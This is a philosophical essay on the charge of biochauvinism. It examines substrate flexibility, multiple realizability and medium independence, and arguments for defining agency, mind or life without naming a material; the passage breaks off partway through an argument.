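# Biochauvinism and the case for theories of agency that are neutral about material

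## What biochauvinism means and where the charge comes from

Biochauvinism is a charge that philosophers of mind and biology bring against one another's theories. A theory is said to be biochauvinist if it restricts mind, life or agency to biological things without showing that their biology explains anything. "Chauvinism" has its ordinary sense of unearned favour for one's own kind, which here means everything that lives, or everything made of carbon compounds as life on Earth is. Philosophers who want to escape the charge try to define an agent or a mind without naming a material. Their strongest opponents reply that a living body must keep rebuilding itself to exist, and that nothing could act without such a body.

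Suppose a probe on a cold moon films a sheet of silicon compounds creeping over bare rock towards warm vents. When a ridge blocks its way, the sheet backs off and goes round. When falling gravel tears it, it draws minerals from the rock and closes the hole, and afterwards it keeps clear of that slope. One scientist watching the footage concludes that the sheet is an agent, because it heads for something and corrects itself on the way. Her colleague sees some interesting chemistry. He says the sheet isn't doing anything, because it has no cells or proteins and isn't alive.

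More footage will not help them, because they already agree about how the sheet behaves. Whether the colleague is a biochauvinist depends on the reason he gives for his verdict. If he says that cells do some job that agency requires and that nothing in the sheet does it, he has made an argument that the two of them can check. If he can add only that agents are living things and the sheet is not alive, he has repeated his verdict without giving a reason for it.

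The *substrate* of a property is the physical material or lower-level system in which the property occurs, such as silicon compounds in the sheet or cells in a dog. A system *realizes* a state or process when its parts, arranged and interacting as they are, amount to that state or process. Both a set of gears and a chip can realize addition. *Agency* is the capacity of a system to act, as opposed to merely undergoing or causing events. A falling rock can cause a dent, but it does not act. Rival accounts of agency differ on what acting requires beyond causing.

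### From carbon chauvinism to biochauvinism

The charge of biochauvinism predates the word. In *The Cosmic Connection*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1973) called it "chauvinism" to assume that life elsewhere must in some major way resemble life here. He worried that because all organisms on Earth descend from a single origin of life, biologists cannot easily tell which of their features life would have anywhere and which are accidents of one planet's history. Oxygen chauvinists, for example, rule out any planet that lacks oxygen, although life on Earth began without it and the gas still poisons many organisms. Temperature chauvinists rule out cold planets. Sagan replied that our molecules rely on hydrogen bonds whose strength suits the temperatures here, and that weaker bonds might serve the same function somewhere colder. He added that chemists had hardly looked into this, partly because they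 prefer to work at comfortable temperatures.

Sagan admitted that, "try as I might," he shared one variety of chauvinism, carbon chauvinism, which is the belief that organisms elsewhere will also consist of carbon compounds. His reasons were that carbon is more abundant in the universe than silicon or germanium and, except at very low temperatures, forms a much wider variety of complex compounds. In one of his group's experiments, a single shock wave passing through a mixture of methane, ethane, ammonia and water turned 38 percent of the ammonia into amino acids. Carbon chauvinism of this kind is a prediction about what explorers will find. If they found a silicon organism, someone who had made the prediction could accept that it was alive and admit the error. Biochauvinism, by contrast, rests on a rule under which the silicon sheet could never qualify, whatever anyone discovered about it.

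The word comes from a dispute about cognition. In *Extended Life*, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo (2009) defended enactivism, a school of thought that explains cognition by the way living things sustain themselves and deal with their surroundings. He claimed that enactivists had a strong candidate for a "non-species-specific, non-bio-chauvinist definition of cognition", which was sense-making. A system makes sense of its world when it regulates its dealings with that world by norms that come from its own continued existence. For a swimming bacterium, sugar is good and certain other chemicals are bad because of what they do to it.

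In *Was Canguilhem a Biochauvinist?* (2015), the historian and philosopher of biology Charles Wolfe calls the word a recent coinage of Di Paolo's. The attribution rests on Wolfe and is tentative, because two writers could easily have joined "bio" to "chauvinism" independently. Di Paolo is a less surprising source than he may seem. Enactivism looks like the view most closely tied to biology, but he holds that cognition needs a self-sustaining organization, of which a living cell is one example among several. He also insists that the organization must be of perishable matter.

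### Chauvinism and liberalism

Philosophers of mind already had a technical use for the second half of the word. Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), described two opposite ways for a theory of mental states to fail. If the theory is *chauvinist*, some systems that have mental states come out as lacking them. If it is *liberal*, some systems that lack mental states come out as having them. (Liberalism in this sense has nothing to do with politics.)

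Block sorted the main theories of his day by these faults. He classed behaviorism as liberal because it identifies a mental state with a disposition to behave in certain ways given certain stimuli, so anything that produces the right behaviour qualifies, whatever goes on inside it. He classed physicalism, in his use of the term, as chauvinist because it identifies pain with a physical state such as a brain state, and so leaves out "those poor brainless creatures who nonetheless have minds". A theory can also have both faults. The philosopher Jeff Speaks (2018) points out in *Liberalism, chauvinism, and the problem of missing qualia* that behaviorism faces a charge of chauvinism too, because it would deny pain to Hilary Putnam's imaginary "super-spartans", who feel pain and never show it.

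*Functionalism*, which was supposed to do better, defines a mental state by its causal role: what causes it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour results. Block explains the idea with a drinks machine that sells a Coke for a dime and has two internal states. In state S1, a dime produces a Coke and leaves the machine in S1, while a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine to S2. In S2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. These transitions fully define S1 and S2, so gears, relays or a clerk with a notepad could realize them. Functionalists don't think that the machine wants a dime, but they claim that a vastly larger table of states and transitions describes a person, and that pain, for example, is one of the states in it.

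Block then asks what else could realize the larger table. He imagines a body that looks human from outside but has a hollow head. The head contains a bank of lights wired to the sense organs, a set of buttons wired to the motor nerves, a board showing a card with the current state, and a crowd of little men. Each man follows one trivial rule. For example, when the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. By following their rules, the men make the body behave just as you would.

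The better-known version replaces the little men with the population of China. A billion people each get a two-way radio that links them to one another and to the artificial body, and satellites display the current state to everyone. For perhaps an hour, the country and the body together realize the table that describes you. If functionalism is true and you would be in pain during that hour, the system is in pain too. Block doubts that the system has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything.

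The example's force is debatable because it relies on intuition, and nobody has much practice judging whether a system made of a billion people has a mind. A functionalist can answer that a brain described one neuron at a time seems no more likely to have one. But functionalists must still accept or explain away the implication that such a system could have a mind.

The obvious repair is to add requirements to the table. One such repair, which Block calls Psychofunctionalism, takes the causal roles from scientific psychology instead of common sense and, if necessary, describes the inputs and outputs as signals in neurons. This may exclude the radio operators, but it also excludes every creature without neurons, even one that could hold a conversation and mourn its dead, so the theory is chauvinist again. Relaxing the description enough to include that creature is likely to readmit the radio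 operators too. Block concludes that no version of functionalism avoids both faults.

The difficulty extends well beyond functionalism. Adding a condition to a definition can only shrink the class of things that satisfy it, and removing one can only enlarge it, so a theorist with no independent way of telling which cases are right will reduce one risk by raising the other. Removing all mention of material from the definition of an agent avoids one sort of chauvinism but does nothing about liberalism. The definition then counts the silicon sheet as an agent, and perhaps a thermostat and a whirlpool too.

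### What a theory can be chauvinistic about

Accusations of chauvinism have at least three different targets, and a theory can be innocent on one count and guilty on another.

The charge of biochauvinism applies most plainly to theories that require a particular material, such as the view that pain is a state of brain tissue or that only carbon compounds could live.

Being alive is a separate requirement. A theorist who holds that only living things have minds could accept that silicon-based life has a mind, while denying that a nonliving machine built entirely from proteins does. *Demarcating cognition*, a paper on the proper subject matter of the cognitive sciences, proposes a requirement of this type. It argues that relying on intuitions about what has a mind has left the field without a stable target, so researchers should tie the concept of cognition to a material domain that includes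 all living systems, with humans as the central case. The wish for a stable field is a good reason to draw a boundary somewhere, but a weaker reason to believe that nothing outside the boundary thinks. To answer the charge of biochauvinism, a defender has to explain what about living systems matters, a question the paper also addresses.

Philosophers most easily miss chauvinism about function, because a theory can accept many kinds of material and still require human-like functions. The standard example is the extended mind thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, on which things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind. Their test is whether we would call a process cognitive if it happened in the head. A notebook can pass, so paper and ink are acceptable materials, but the head in question is a human one. In a note to *Extended Life*, Di Paolo remarks that the thesis is "still human-chauvinist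 at the functional, if not implementational, level", where the implementation is whatever carries out the function. To apply the test, we start with things that people do and look for what else could do them, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar does none of them. In a paper on extended cognition in animals, Facchin and Leonetti similarly complain that philosophers depict cognitive extension as exclusively human, although many animals rely on the same strategies.

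*A non-species-specific, non-bio-chauvinistic definition of cognition?* (2010), a post on the blog The Bounds of Cognition, questions the need for a new definition and asks Di Paolo why cognitivism doesn't already suffice. Cognitivists hold that cognition is the processing of representations, a definition that mentions neither humans nor neurons. The objection has some force, but Di Paolo's note contains the beginnings of a reply. By "non-species-specific" he means that the notion of cognition itself should be broad enough for other species, not only that non-biological processes can carry out human capabilities. Whether cognitivists fail that standard depends on which kinds of processing they count as cognition, and on whether they chose those kinds by looking only at people.

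The sceptic about the silicon sheet might object that it is made of silicon, that it is not alive, or that it does not deliberate as a person does. His colleague would need a different answer to each objection.

### Vitalism, biochauvinism and Canguilhem

Wolfe approaches the word from the history of biology, where vitalism has given the claim that living things are special a bad reputation. His example of a vitalist is the embryologist Hans Driesch, who separated the two cells of a divided sea urchin egg and found that each grew into a whole larva. Driesch could see no physical structure in the embryo that would account for this. He therefore posited that every organism has a vital force, which he called entelechy, and eventually gave up experiments for philosophy.

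Di Paolo used his new adjective in passing and, as Wolfe (2014) observes in *Holism, Organicism and the Risk of Biochauvinism*, did not define it. Wolfe suggests that biochauvinism is what remains of vitalism once biologists have dropped the vital forces. The biochauvinist claims only that living beings, unlike tables, chairs and protons, are "ontologically specific, not to say special", meaning that they are a distinct kind of thing whatever anyone thinks about them.

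In the 2015 paper Wolfe separates three positions. The first, strong vitalism, has a metaphysical foundation, as Driesch's did. The second, biochauvinism, is a working scientist's vitalism that drops most of the metaphysics and leans towards the organism as a whole. The third is the position of Georges Canguilhem (1904–1995), a French philosopher trained in medicine who sometimes called himself a vitalist, half playfully. Canguilhem rejected entelechies, and he quoted with approval Spinoza's view that human beings are parts of nature and do not form a kingdom within a kingdom. But he also thought that living things create norms. He saw health as the ability to fall ill and recover by establishing a new order in the body, and he thought that even an amoeba prefers some things and excludes others. He called the organism "an entirely exceptional mode of being" because an organism meets the norm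 for its existence simply by existing.

Wolfe gives a mixed answer to the question in his title. He finds Canguilhem more cautious than theorists such as Francisco Varela, who offered empirical criteria for what counts as living. Canguilhem thought that part of what is special about organisms lies in the observer, because to be an organism is to have a point of view on other organisms. But Wolfe finds him more biochauvinistic than many of his contemporaries, and notes that he adds an existential element, the patient's lived experience of illness, which medical knowledge cannot cancel.

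Wolfe uses "biochauvinist" for a position that a sensible person might hold. In the 2014 paper he asks whether a small amount of biochauvinism is acceptable, and he is inclined to allow it where it means close attention to how biological systems are organized in their actual materials. He is more skeptical of lists of properties that supposedly set life apart, because somebody can usually build a device with the same property. His example is homeostasis, which was reproduced in a machine called the homeostat.

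As an accusation, "biochauvinism" needs the narrower meaning given at the start, which is restricting agency to biological things without explaining why. A philosopher who restricts agency to living things and explains what being alive contributes may be mistaken, but the charge does not apply to her.

### Life, agency, mind and consciousness

The charge also changes with the property at issue. Whether something is alive depends on what kind of process keeps it going. It is an agent if it acts, it has a mind if it has states such as perceptions, memories and beliefs, and it is conscious if being that thing feels like something.

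Life, action, belief and feeling do not always occur together. A dormant seed is alive but does almost nothing. A patient under deep general anaesthesia is alive, and presumably still believes that Paris is in France, but does not act or feel. Even Di Paolo, who connects cognition to life more closely than most, denies that the organism and the cogniser are the same. Block's nation of China casts the most doubt on whether the system feels, and a reader could accept that it stores information and solves problems while denying that it feels pain.

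A restriction to biology may therefore be reasonable for one of the four properties and arbitrary for another. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on biological properties that running a program does not reproduce. A person could accept that and still call the silicon sheet an agent. They could also call it an agent while denying that it is alive. The sceptic in the example went from "it isn't alive" to "it isn't doing anything" without giving the premise connecting life to agency that this step needs.

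## What it means for a theory to be neutral about material

A theory has *material neutrality* if its conditions for being an agent, a mind or a living thing don't mention any particular material. For example, if an agent is anything that pursues a goal and corrects itself on the way, the silicon sheet may well be one. This neutrality is a matter of wording, so a theorist can achieve it by deleting any mention of a particular material. How many materials could satisfy the theory also depends on physics and chemistry, and it is seldom just one or all of them.

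### Degrees of flexibility

The older terms "substrate dependent" and "substrate independent" suggest that a property must be one or the other. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in their 2026 draft *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, prefer the term *substrate flexibility*, which comes in degrees. A property is flexible to the extent that it does not constrain its possible substrates. (The draft's defining sentence omits the "not", but the sentences around it make the meaning plain.) A property is completely substrate dependent if only one substrate will do, and completely substrate independent if any will. Almost every property that anyone cares about lies between these extremes.

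Being made of gold depends entirely on material. Digesting depends on it somewhat less. To digest food is to break it down into molecules small enough for a body to absorb. Human stomachs and pitcher plants use different juices to do this, and a flask of acid and enzymes can do much of it without any living thing. But whatever digests food has to react chemically with it, so glass and helium won't work. A mousetrap only has to catch a mouse, so it can use steel springs, glue or a bucket with a tilting lid, though it can't be made of butter. Computing a sum depends on material even less. Beads on wires, gears and chips can all do it, because adding requires only some states that stay distinct from one another and change in the right pattern. The material still matters, though, since a puddle can't hold a carried digit.

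Pober and Schwitzgebel admit that flexibility, as they define it, is easy to achieve. Two corkscrews of the same shape that differ only in the colour of their plastic have slightly different substrates. They therefore reserve the word "substantial" for bigger differences. Life would be substantially flexible if some organisms differed from those on Earth in building blocks as basic as amino and nucleic acids. They need this notion for their argument that some creatures with other chemistries are probably conscious.

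### Three claims that pass for one

People who call a theory neutral about material may mean that it names no material, that many materials could satisfy it, or that any material could. One of these claims can be true of a theory while another is false.

A description that names no material can still fit only one. For example, mercury is the only match for "an element that is liquid at 20 degrees Celsius and conducts electricity well". Conversely, a recipe that calls for a metal or ceramic dish names materials but still leaves the cook plenty of choice.

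To say that many materials could satisfy a theory is to make a claim about the world, which needs evidence about animals and machines that careful wording can't replace. When the theory concerns the mind, philosophers call this claim *multiple realizability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* presents it as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single mental kind, such as pain.

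The claim that any material would do has almost no defenders among those who spell it out. Nobody can make a cup out of air or, as Pober and Schwitzgebel point out, a hard drive out of cheese. Proving that cheese could not have a mind would refute only this extreme claim. It would leave open whether silicon would do, and it would give no reason to write carbon into the definition. Likewise, leaving carbon out of the definition does not show that anything without carbon could satisfy it.

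### Medium independence

Some philosophers think that computation, and perhaps the mind, is independent of its material in an especially strong sense, which Gualtiero Piccinini calls *medium independence*. In *Mechanisms, Multiple Realizability, and Medium Independence*, Piccinini (2020) starts with weaker notions. A property has *variable realizability* if different lower-level properties can realize it, which is very common. For example, one mousetrap may have a steel spring and another a brass one. Multiple realizability also requires different mechanisms. Catching mice meets this stricter standard because a spring trap snaps shut, while a glue trap holds the mouse by its feet.

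A medium-independent process must also be able to take its inputs and deliver its outputs in different forms. Adding 2 and 3 to get 5 meets this condition, since the numbers can be represented by voltages, holes in a card or positions of beads. Catching mice does not, because every mousetrap needs a mouse. In a comment on the blog post *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, Piccinini explains that the definition of a medium-independent process mentions only certain degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways in which a medium can vary. Morse code, for example, requires a medium that allows short signals, long signals and pauses, such as a lamp or a buzzer. A medium-independent process is therefore multiply realizable, except in unusual cases such as a process as large as the universe, which would leave no material for a second version. The converse does not hold,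 since catching mice is multiply realizable but not medium-independent.

A theorist can be neutral about material without holding that agency is medium independent. Suppose that part of what makes the silicon sheet an agent is that it mends itself. A theory with this condition can still be neutral, because other materials might also tear and heal. But the sheet needs real minerals to close a real hole, and a computer that modelled its every movement numerically would not mend anything. A theorist who thinks that agency consists only in how signals lead to choices can call it medium independent, but that is an extra claim she has to defend.

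A solution can be spoken or written, but this does not show that problems can be solved in any suitable medium. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that this inference confuses a process with its outputs. A chess machine may announce its move as a pattern of pixels, a spoken phrase or a shifted piece, but these count as the same move only because we translate between them so easily. Their variety is no evidence about how many kinds of mechanism could have chosen the move.

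The philosopher of neuroscience Mazviita Chirimuuta doubts that signalling in the brain is medium independent at all. In *the case against medium independence*, Chirimuuta (2024) observes that a digital computer needs a sharp division between the few properties that carry its code, such as two voltage ranges for 0 and 1, and all the rest, which engineers must keep from interfering. This takes energy, for instance to run the fans. She compares it to sending messages by the positions of sheep on a hillside. You could use electric fences to keep the sheep where the code allows, and then any other objects that fit on the paths would work as well. Or you could let the sheep roam and slowly work out a convention for reading their movements, which depend on the weather, the terrain and how hungry the sheep are. Free-roaming sheep take less energy and convey more, but you can't swap them for goats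 without changing the messages. Since brains must use energy sparingly, she expects evolution to have favoured the second kind of signalling, which depends on the material that carries it.

This is a good reason to expect brains to exploit the peculiarities of their cells, but a more wasteful system may still be able to do what brains do. A defender of medium independence can also argue that addition doesn't depend on its medium, even though every actual adding machine does, including on its fans. The disagreement is over whether a brain performs any process that we can separate from its cells as we separate addition from gears. Chirimuuta thinks that every attempt to abstract such a process will leave out something that matters to the signal.

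### The problem of grain

How flexible a property is depends on how finely we describe it. For example, digesting lactose, the sugar in milk, can be described coarsely as splitting each lactose molecule into two simpler sugars, glucose and galactose. The enzyme lactase does this in your gut. Dairies do it with enzymes from yeasts and moulds, and hot acid works too.

A more detailed description of the job leaves fewer materials that can do it. Requiring lactose to be split at body temperature in a nearly neutral liquid, without outside heat, rules out hot acid. Requiring the reaction to match the rate in your gut exactly, and to slow down by the same amount as galactose builds up, also rules out the yeast and mould enzymes. That leaves human lactase, or something so close to it that the difference hardly matters.

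A definition of an agent can leave out any mention of carbon, cells or proteins and still exclude everything except life on Earth, if it requires enough detail about how an agent functions. Cao cites the philosopher William Lycan's remark that "neuron" can be as much a functional description as "pain", and she accepts that a very fine-grained functionalism leads towards biological chauvinism.

Coarse descriptions carry the opposite risk, which Block called liberalism. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar defends a functionalism on which all that matters about a brain is how its outputs depend on its inputs, regardless of its internal wiring. He illustrates the view with Blockhead, an imaginary body whose brain is a computer with an enormous set of spreadsheets. The computer looks up the current pattern of sensory signals, sends the muscles the signal in the next cell,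 and opens whichever sheet comes next. With the right spreadsheets, the body behaves exactly as you would. Input-output functionalists like Pelczar think Blockhead has a mind, but functionalists who care about internal wiring deny it.

People also go wrong by describing mental states and brains at different levels of detail. Cao reports an argument by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale about the octopus, which philosophers often cite as a creature that feels pain with a very different brain from ours. "Pain" is a coarse description, while the differences between the brains appear only in a fine one. The two brains also look alike when described as coarsely as the pain, and the octopus's pain probably differs from ours when described as finely as the brains. Anyone who claims to have found one state in two materials should check that the states and the materials were described in equal detail.

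### Energy and neurons

The philosopher of cognitive science Paul Thagard (2022) argues in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* that real information processing depends on energy, and energy depends on material substrates, so information processing depends on them too. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. He cites a 2020 estimate that an artificial neural network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the day, 25 million times as much. Processing speed also depends heavily on energy, and it matters because an animal that recognizes predators too slowly will not survive to reproduce.

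Thagard grants that the argument isn't strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. He uses the phrase to mean that changes in the material cause important changes in the processing. A car's range depends on its power source in that sense, yet petrol and batteries can both move cars. So the argument counts against the claim that any material would do, and gives us reason not to assume that changing the material has no important effects, but it doesn't show that only one material would do. Thagard does not conclude that artificial intelligence is impossible. Some of his evidence comes from chips with neuron-like units, which are made of silicon, as ordinary computer chips are, but can do a task on less energy.

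How finely we describe a role also determines whether energy use is part of it. Two pocket calculators do the same sum even if one drains its battery twice as fast. But the energy a hungry animal uses to think affects what it has to do next, so a theory of how animals act may have to include it.

Cao argues more generally that a thing's function limits what it can be made of, and that philosophers have underestimated these limits because they choose examples with a single, simple purpose. A doorstop can be almost anything heavy. If it must also be transparent, waterproof and safe for a dog to chew, far fewer materials will do. Brain cells are like the second doorstop, because evolution has entangled their signalling with their metabolism.

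Cao's main target is a thought experiment that David Chalmers developed in detail. Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to its inputs as the old neuron would have. You go on talking as before, so it seems the neurons were not needed. Cao asks what the chips would have to do. A neuron's outputs include changes to its own state, because these alter how it will respond later. A neuron is also sensitive to nitric oxide, which spreads through brain tissue without using synapses, and to neighbouring support cells called astrocytes. A chip that calculated all this would have to keep pace with the rest of the brain, but simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing. Pober and Schwitzgebel, who find the argument convincing, conclude that probably only another biological neuron could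 match a real one so exactly.

One reply is that a functional duplicate need not match the brain exactly. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, a talk that credits Cao throughout, Godfrey-Smith (2023) denies that a perfect functional duplicate in other hardware makes sense. He argues that something will always take a millisecond longer, so duplicates can only be more or less similar. Chalmers, responding to the talk, pointed out that biological systems are noisy. A brain's response to a given input varies within a range, and a duplicate that stays within that range does as well as the brain reliably can. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change as they work, so small differences accumulate. But he concedes that the argument from fine-grained differences alone does not show that the biological details are important.

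Another possibility is that the important functions appear only at an intermediate level of detail. In a passage Cao quotes, Chirimuuta compares them to the spiral of a tornado, which persists while everything in it swirls. Living cells could then be crucial to how a brain works, although other materials could carry the same pattern. Cao agrees that descriptions at this level would be good to have but is less sure that they exist.

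Pober and Schwitzgebel accept Cao's case about humans but deny that it generalizes. If a humanlike mind requires every detail of human neurons, other materials cannot have humanlike minds, but they may still have minds of another kind. This seems right, and it applies even more strongly to agency. An octopus acts, but it is far from a detailed duplicate of a person, so whatever makes both of them agents must be coarser than the role Cao describes. Cao limits her own claims in a similar way. She has doubts about reproducing the whole range of a typical organism's brain functions, but is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing narrow capacities under restricted conditions.

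### A test for chauvinism

Cao would reject many of the same candidates a biochauvinist would, but she gives a reason. According to Pelczar, Cao thinks biology is necessary only because it makes a functional contribution that nothing else can make, whereas Block thinks its contribution is not functional at all.

Brains are greyish pink, and Cao thinks it plausible that no collection of green-looking materials could duplicate everything a brain does. If so, every green candidate would fail, but its colour would still be the wrong reason to reject it, because a brain's pinkness has no function.

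A restriction is chauvinistic when the excluded system lacks only a feature that the theory doesn't need to explain how agents manage to act. One can test for this by removing that feature from the theory's account and checking whether the account still explains as much.

Suppose a theory explains action by sensing, comparing and correcting, and its defender rejects the silicon sheet because it has no proteins. The rejection is chauvinistic because the theory explains action just as well without mentioning proteins. Denying that a simulated stomach digests is not chauvinistic, because no food breaks down in it. A rejection is also not chauvinistic if it has grounds other than material. The same theorist can exclude a rock, which has no proteins either, because it has no way of correcting its course.

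But people disagree about which features matter to the explanation. One theorist may want to explain how the sheet finds its way round a ridge. Being alive adds nothing to her explanation, so by the test she would be a chauvinist if she required it. Another may want to explain why getting round the ridge is good for the sheet, and he may think that nothing can be good or bad for a thing that cannot die, which makes being alive an important part of his explanation. The test doesn't settle which of these facts a theory of agency ought to explain. Chirimuuta's roaming sheep raise a further difficulty, since in a system where weather, terrain and hunger all affect the message, there may be no clear line between the features that contribute to an explanation and those that don't.

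Under this test, the second theorist has to show that acting requires having something at stake, and that only living things have anything at stake. If he can show both, his restriction is not chauvinistic, whatever it excludes.

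## The arguments for leaving material out of the definition

Theorists who leave material out of the definition of an agent need to justify that choice, just as those who require a living body do. Philosophers and biologists have offered several arguments for leaving it out, but they developed most of them for minds or for life. An argument that succeeds for hunger or metabolism may fail for action, so it matters which property each premise is about.

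### Different nervous systems, the same state

The best-known argument comes from Hilary Putnam's *The nature of mental states* (1975), first published in 1967. Putnam argued against the view that pain, hunger and every other psychological state is a physical-chemical state of the brain.

1. Animals with very different nervous systems, such as humans and octopuses, can be in the same mental state, such as hunger.
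2. The physical states that realize hunger in these animals are of different kinds.
3. A mental state that occurs in several physical kinds is not identical to any one of them.
4. So a definition of hunger should not name a physical kind.

Putnam's opponent has to find a physical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or mollusc, and that could not occur in a creature incapable of pain. The state must also occur in any extraterrestrial that feels pain. Since the opponent makes the same claim about every psychological state, a single exception would refute the theory. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that hunger, or something like it, would be an exception.

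He presented this as an empirical hypothesis. He admitted that evolution might conceivably arrive at the same physical basis for pain all over the universe, since octopuses and mammals have evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells. But he thought a functional account was more likely to be right, because we recognize hunger and thirst by behavior. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it tended to look for drink and to stop once it had had enough. When two animals behave alike, we have some reason to expect a similar organization inside them and much less reason to expect similar chemistry.

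Putnam's definition of pain is less neutral about material than its reputation suggests. It uses a table like the one for Block's drinks machine, with probabilities added. The table puts so few limits on the internal states that a body with an immaterial soul could fit it. However, Putnam assumes that the physical make-up of the sense organs and the organs of movement is specified.

Bechtel and Mundale attack premise 2 in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997) and in a longer version with the same title (1999). Part of their objection is the mismatch of grain described earlier, but they also appeal to what neuroscientists do. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the human cortex at the start of the twentieth century, studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave areas in different species the same number when he thought they corresponded. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas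 in the macaque, mainly to understand human vision. If each species realized the same psychological function in its own way, we should learn little about people by studying macaques, but we learn a great deal.

Sungsu Kim replies in *Testing Multiple Realizability* that the similarity between human and macaque visual areas is the wrong sort of evidence, because both species inherited those areas from a common ancestor. The areas would be similar even if many other arrangements could perform the same function. The useful comparisons are between traits that evolved separately, such as the wings of birds and bats.

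Evidence from more distant relatives has the same weakness. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use one molecular signalling pathway to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. The philosopher John Bickle, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, takes this as a sign that memory has a single physical basis. But he thinks animals have kept the pathway from their ancestors because mutations in such basic cellular machinery almost always do harm. That may preserve the pathway even if memory could work without it. Bechtel and Mundale limit their claim to organic life.

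Lawrence Shapiro's objection, published in 2000, depends less on what neuroscientists discover. He argues that if two systems share many of the properties that matter to the function, they are not distinct realizations, but if they share few, we gain little by treating them as one kind. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so he counts them as one realization. A spring trap and a glue trap work differently, but almost nothing interesting is true of both. The laws that cover them are, in Shapiro's phrase, "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice.

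Ken Aizawa, who defends multiple realization, points to systems in which one difference makes up for another. His example, in the comments on Polger and Shapiro's blog post *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, is the reflex that keeps the image on your retina steady when you move your head. Heads grow between infancy and adulthood, so the reflex apparently has to adapt to keep achieving the same result. Polger and Shapiro answer that nobody thought variation of this kind prevented scientists from reducing psychology to neuroscience, as multiple realization was supposed to. That answer matters less here, because someone defining agency only needs to know whether different mechanisms can do the same thing.

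In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro set a demanding standard for multiple realization. Two systems must perform the same function in relevantly different ways, and the features that differ must contribute to performing that function. They argue that an experiment on ferrets fails this test. Researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The animals could see, but not as well as ordinary ferrets, so the unusual wiring came with a different visual capacity. Camera eyes and compound eyes do pass the test. Polger and Shapiro accept that multiple realization occurs, but they deny that it is common enough among mental states to refute the view that minds are brains.

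Some philosophers think that evidence of this sort is beside the point. Richard Fumerton says that anyone who has watched enough *Star Trek* knows that creatures with radically different brains could share our mental states. Polger and Shapiro reply that what is possible for a mental state depends on what mental states are, and that we choose between theories of what they are partly on evidence. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) suggest that philosophers like Fumerton find the thesis obvious because they think of minds as programs, which can run on many machines. But a process isn't a computation just because we can describe it as one. We can describe digestion as taking undigested food as input and giving digested food as output, but that doesn't make the stomach a computer.

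Most of this dispute is about whether two animals share exactly the same mental state. Agency doesn't depend on the answer, because octopuses act whether or not their hunger is the same state as ours. But octopuses and people are both made of carbon-based cells, so comparing them supports neutrality about anatomy without showing whether something made of silicon could be an agent. Shapiro's dilemma also applies to agency. If the octopus and the silicon sheet have in common only that they head for things, a theory that covers both will not tell us much.

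### One sample of life

Sagan's worry about inherited accidents leads to an argument that does apply to chemistry.

1. All known living things descend from one origin of life.
2. Some of the features they share may be accidents of that origin, which life elsewhere could lack.
3. With only one example, biologists cannot reliably tell these accidents from the features that life requires.
4. So a definition of life should not include the materials of known organisms.

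In *Artificial Life* (1989), the computer scientist Christopher Langton wrote that nothing in biology's charter restricts it to carbon-based life, and that biologists had studied only that kind because no other was available. He wanted researchers to build new examples so that they could study "life as it could be" alongside life as we know it. Researchers in the field of artificial life have since worked with simulations, robots and chemical mixtures.

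It is not clear that chemical compounds can give biologists a second example of life. In *Hybrid Life*, Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022) mention compounds that show forms of self-replication, evolution and homeostasis (the maintenance of steady internal conditions). These compounds are a second example only if they are alive. Biologists would need a definition of life to decide that, and the second example was supposed to help them write one.

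A more basic objection is that one sample is equally poor evidence that other materials would work. Someone who has met only one family, all of them left-handed, has no good reason to define families as left-handed, but hasn't learnt that right-handed families exist either.

A defender of neutrality can accept this, because the conclusion concerns only the wording of the definition.

The philosopher Carol Cleland draws a more cautious lesson from our single sample of life. She thinks it is a mistake to look for a definition of life now, because a definition only spells out what we already mean by a word. Before chemists knew about molecules, someone might have defined water as a clear, drinkable liquid, but refining that definition would not have revealed that water is H2O. In her view, biologists need a general theory of living systems, and they cannot build a reliable one from a single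 example.

This is a problem for neutral definitions as well. A theorist who replaces "carbon" with "repairs itself" or "evolves by natural selection" has taken her new conditions from the same organisms. Self-repair might be as much a local accident as carbon is. Baltieri and colleagues warn that researchers who abstract from chemistry may discard properties of a material that turn out to be necessary, while those who concentrate on the chemistry may miss what is general. If premise 3 is true, we should be tentative about every condition taken from known life, including the functional ones.

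The premises are about life, but similar ones hold for agency, since every undisputed agent is a living thing with the same ancestry. Action offers slightly more variety to study, because octopuses and vertebrates evolved large brains separately. Biologists therefore have at least two samples of complicated behaviour to compare, although both kinds of brain use neurons.

### What explains the behaviour

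Neither argument so far shows why the definition should include organization but not material. Functionalists usually answer that organization is what explains an agent's behavior.

1. A definition of a capacity should include only what helps to explain that capacity.
2. What explains a system's behaviour as an agent is the way its parts are organized.
3. The same organization could occur in different materials.
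4. So a definition of agency should describe the organization and leave the material out.

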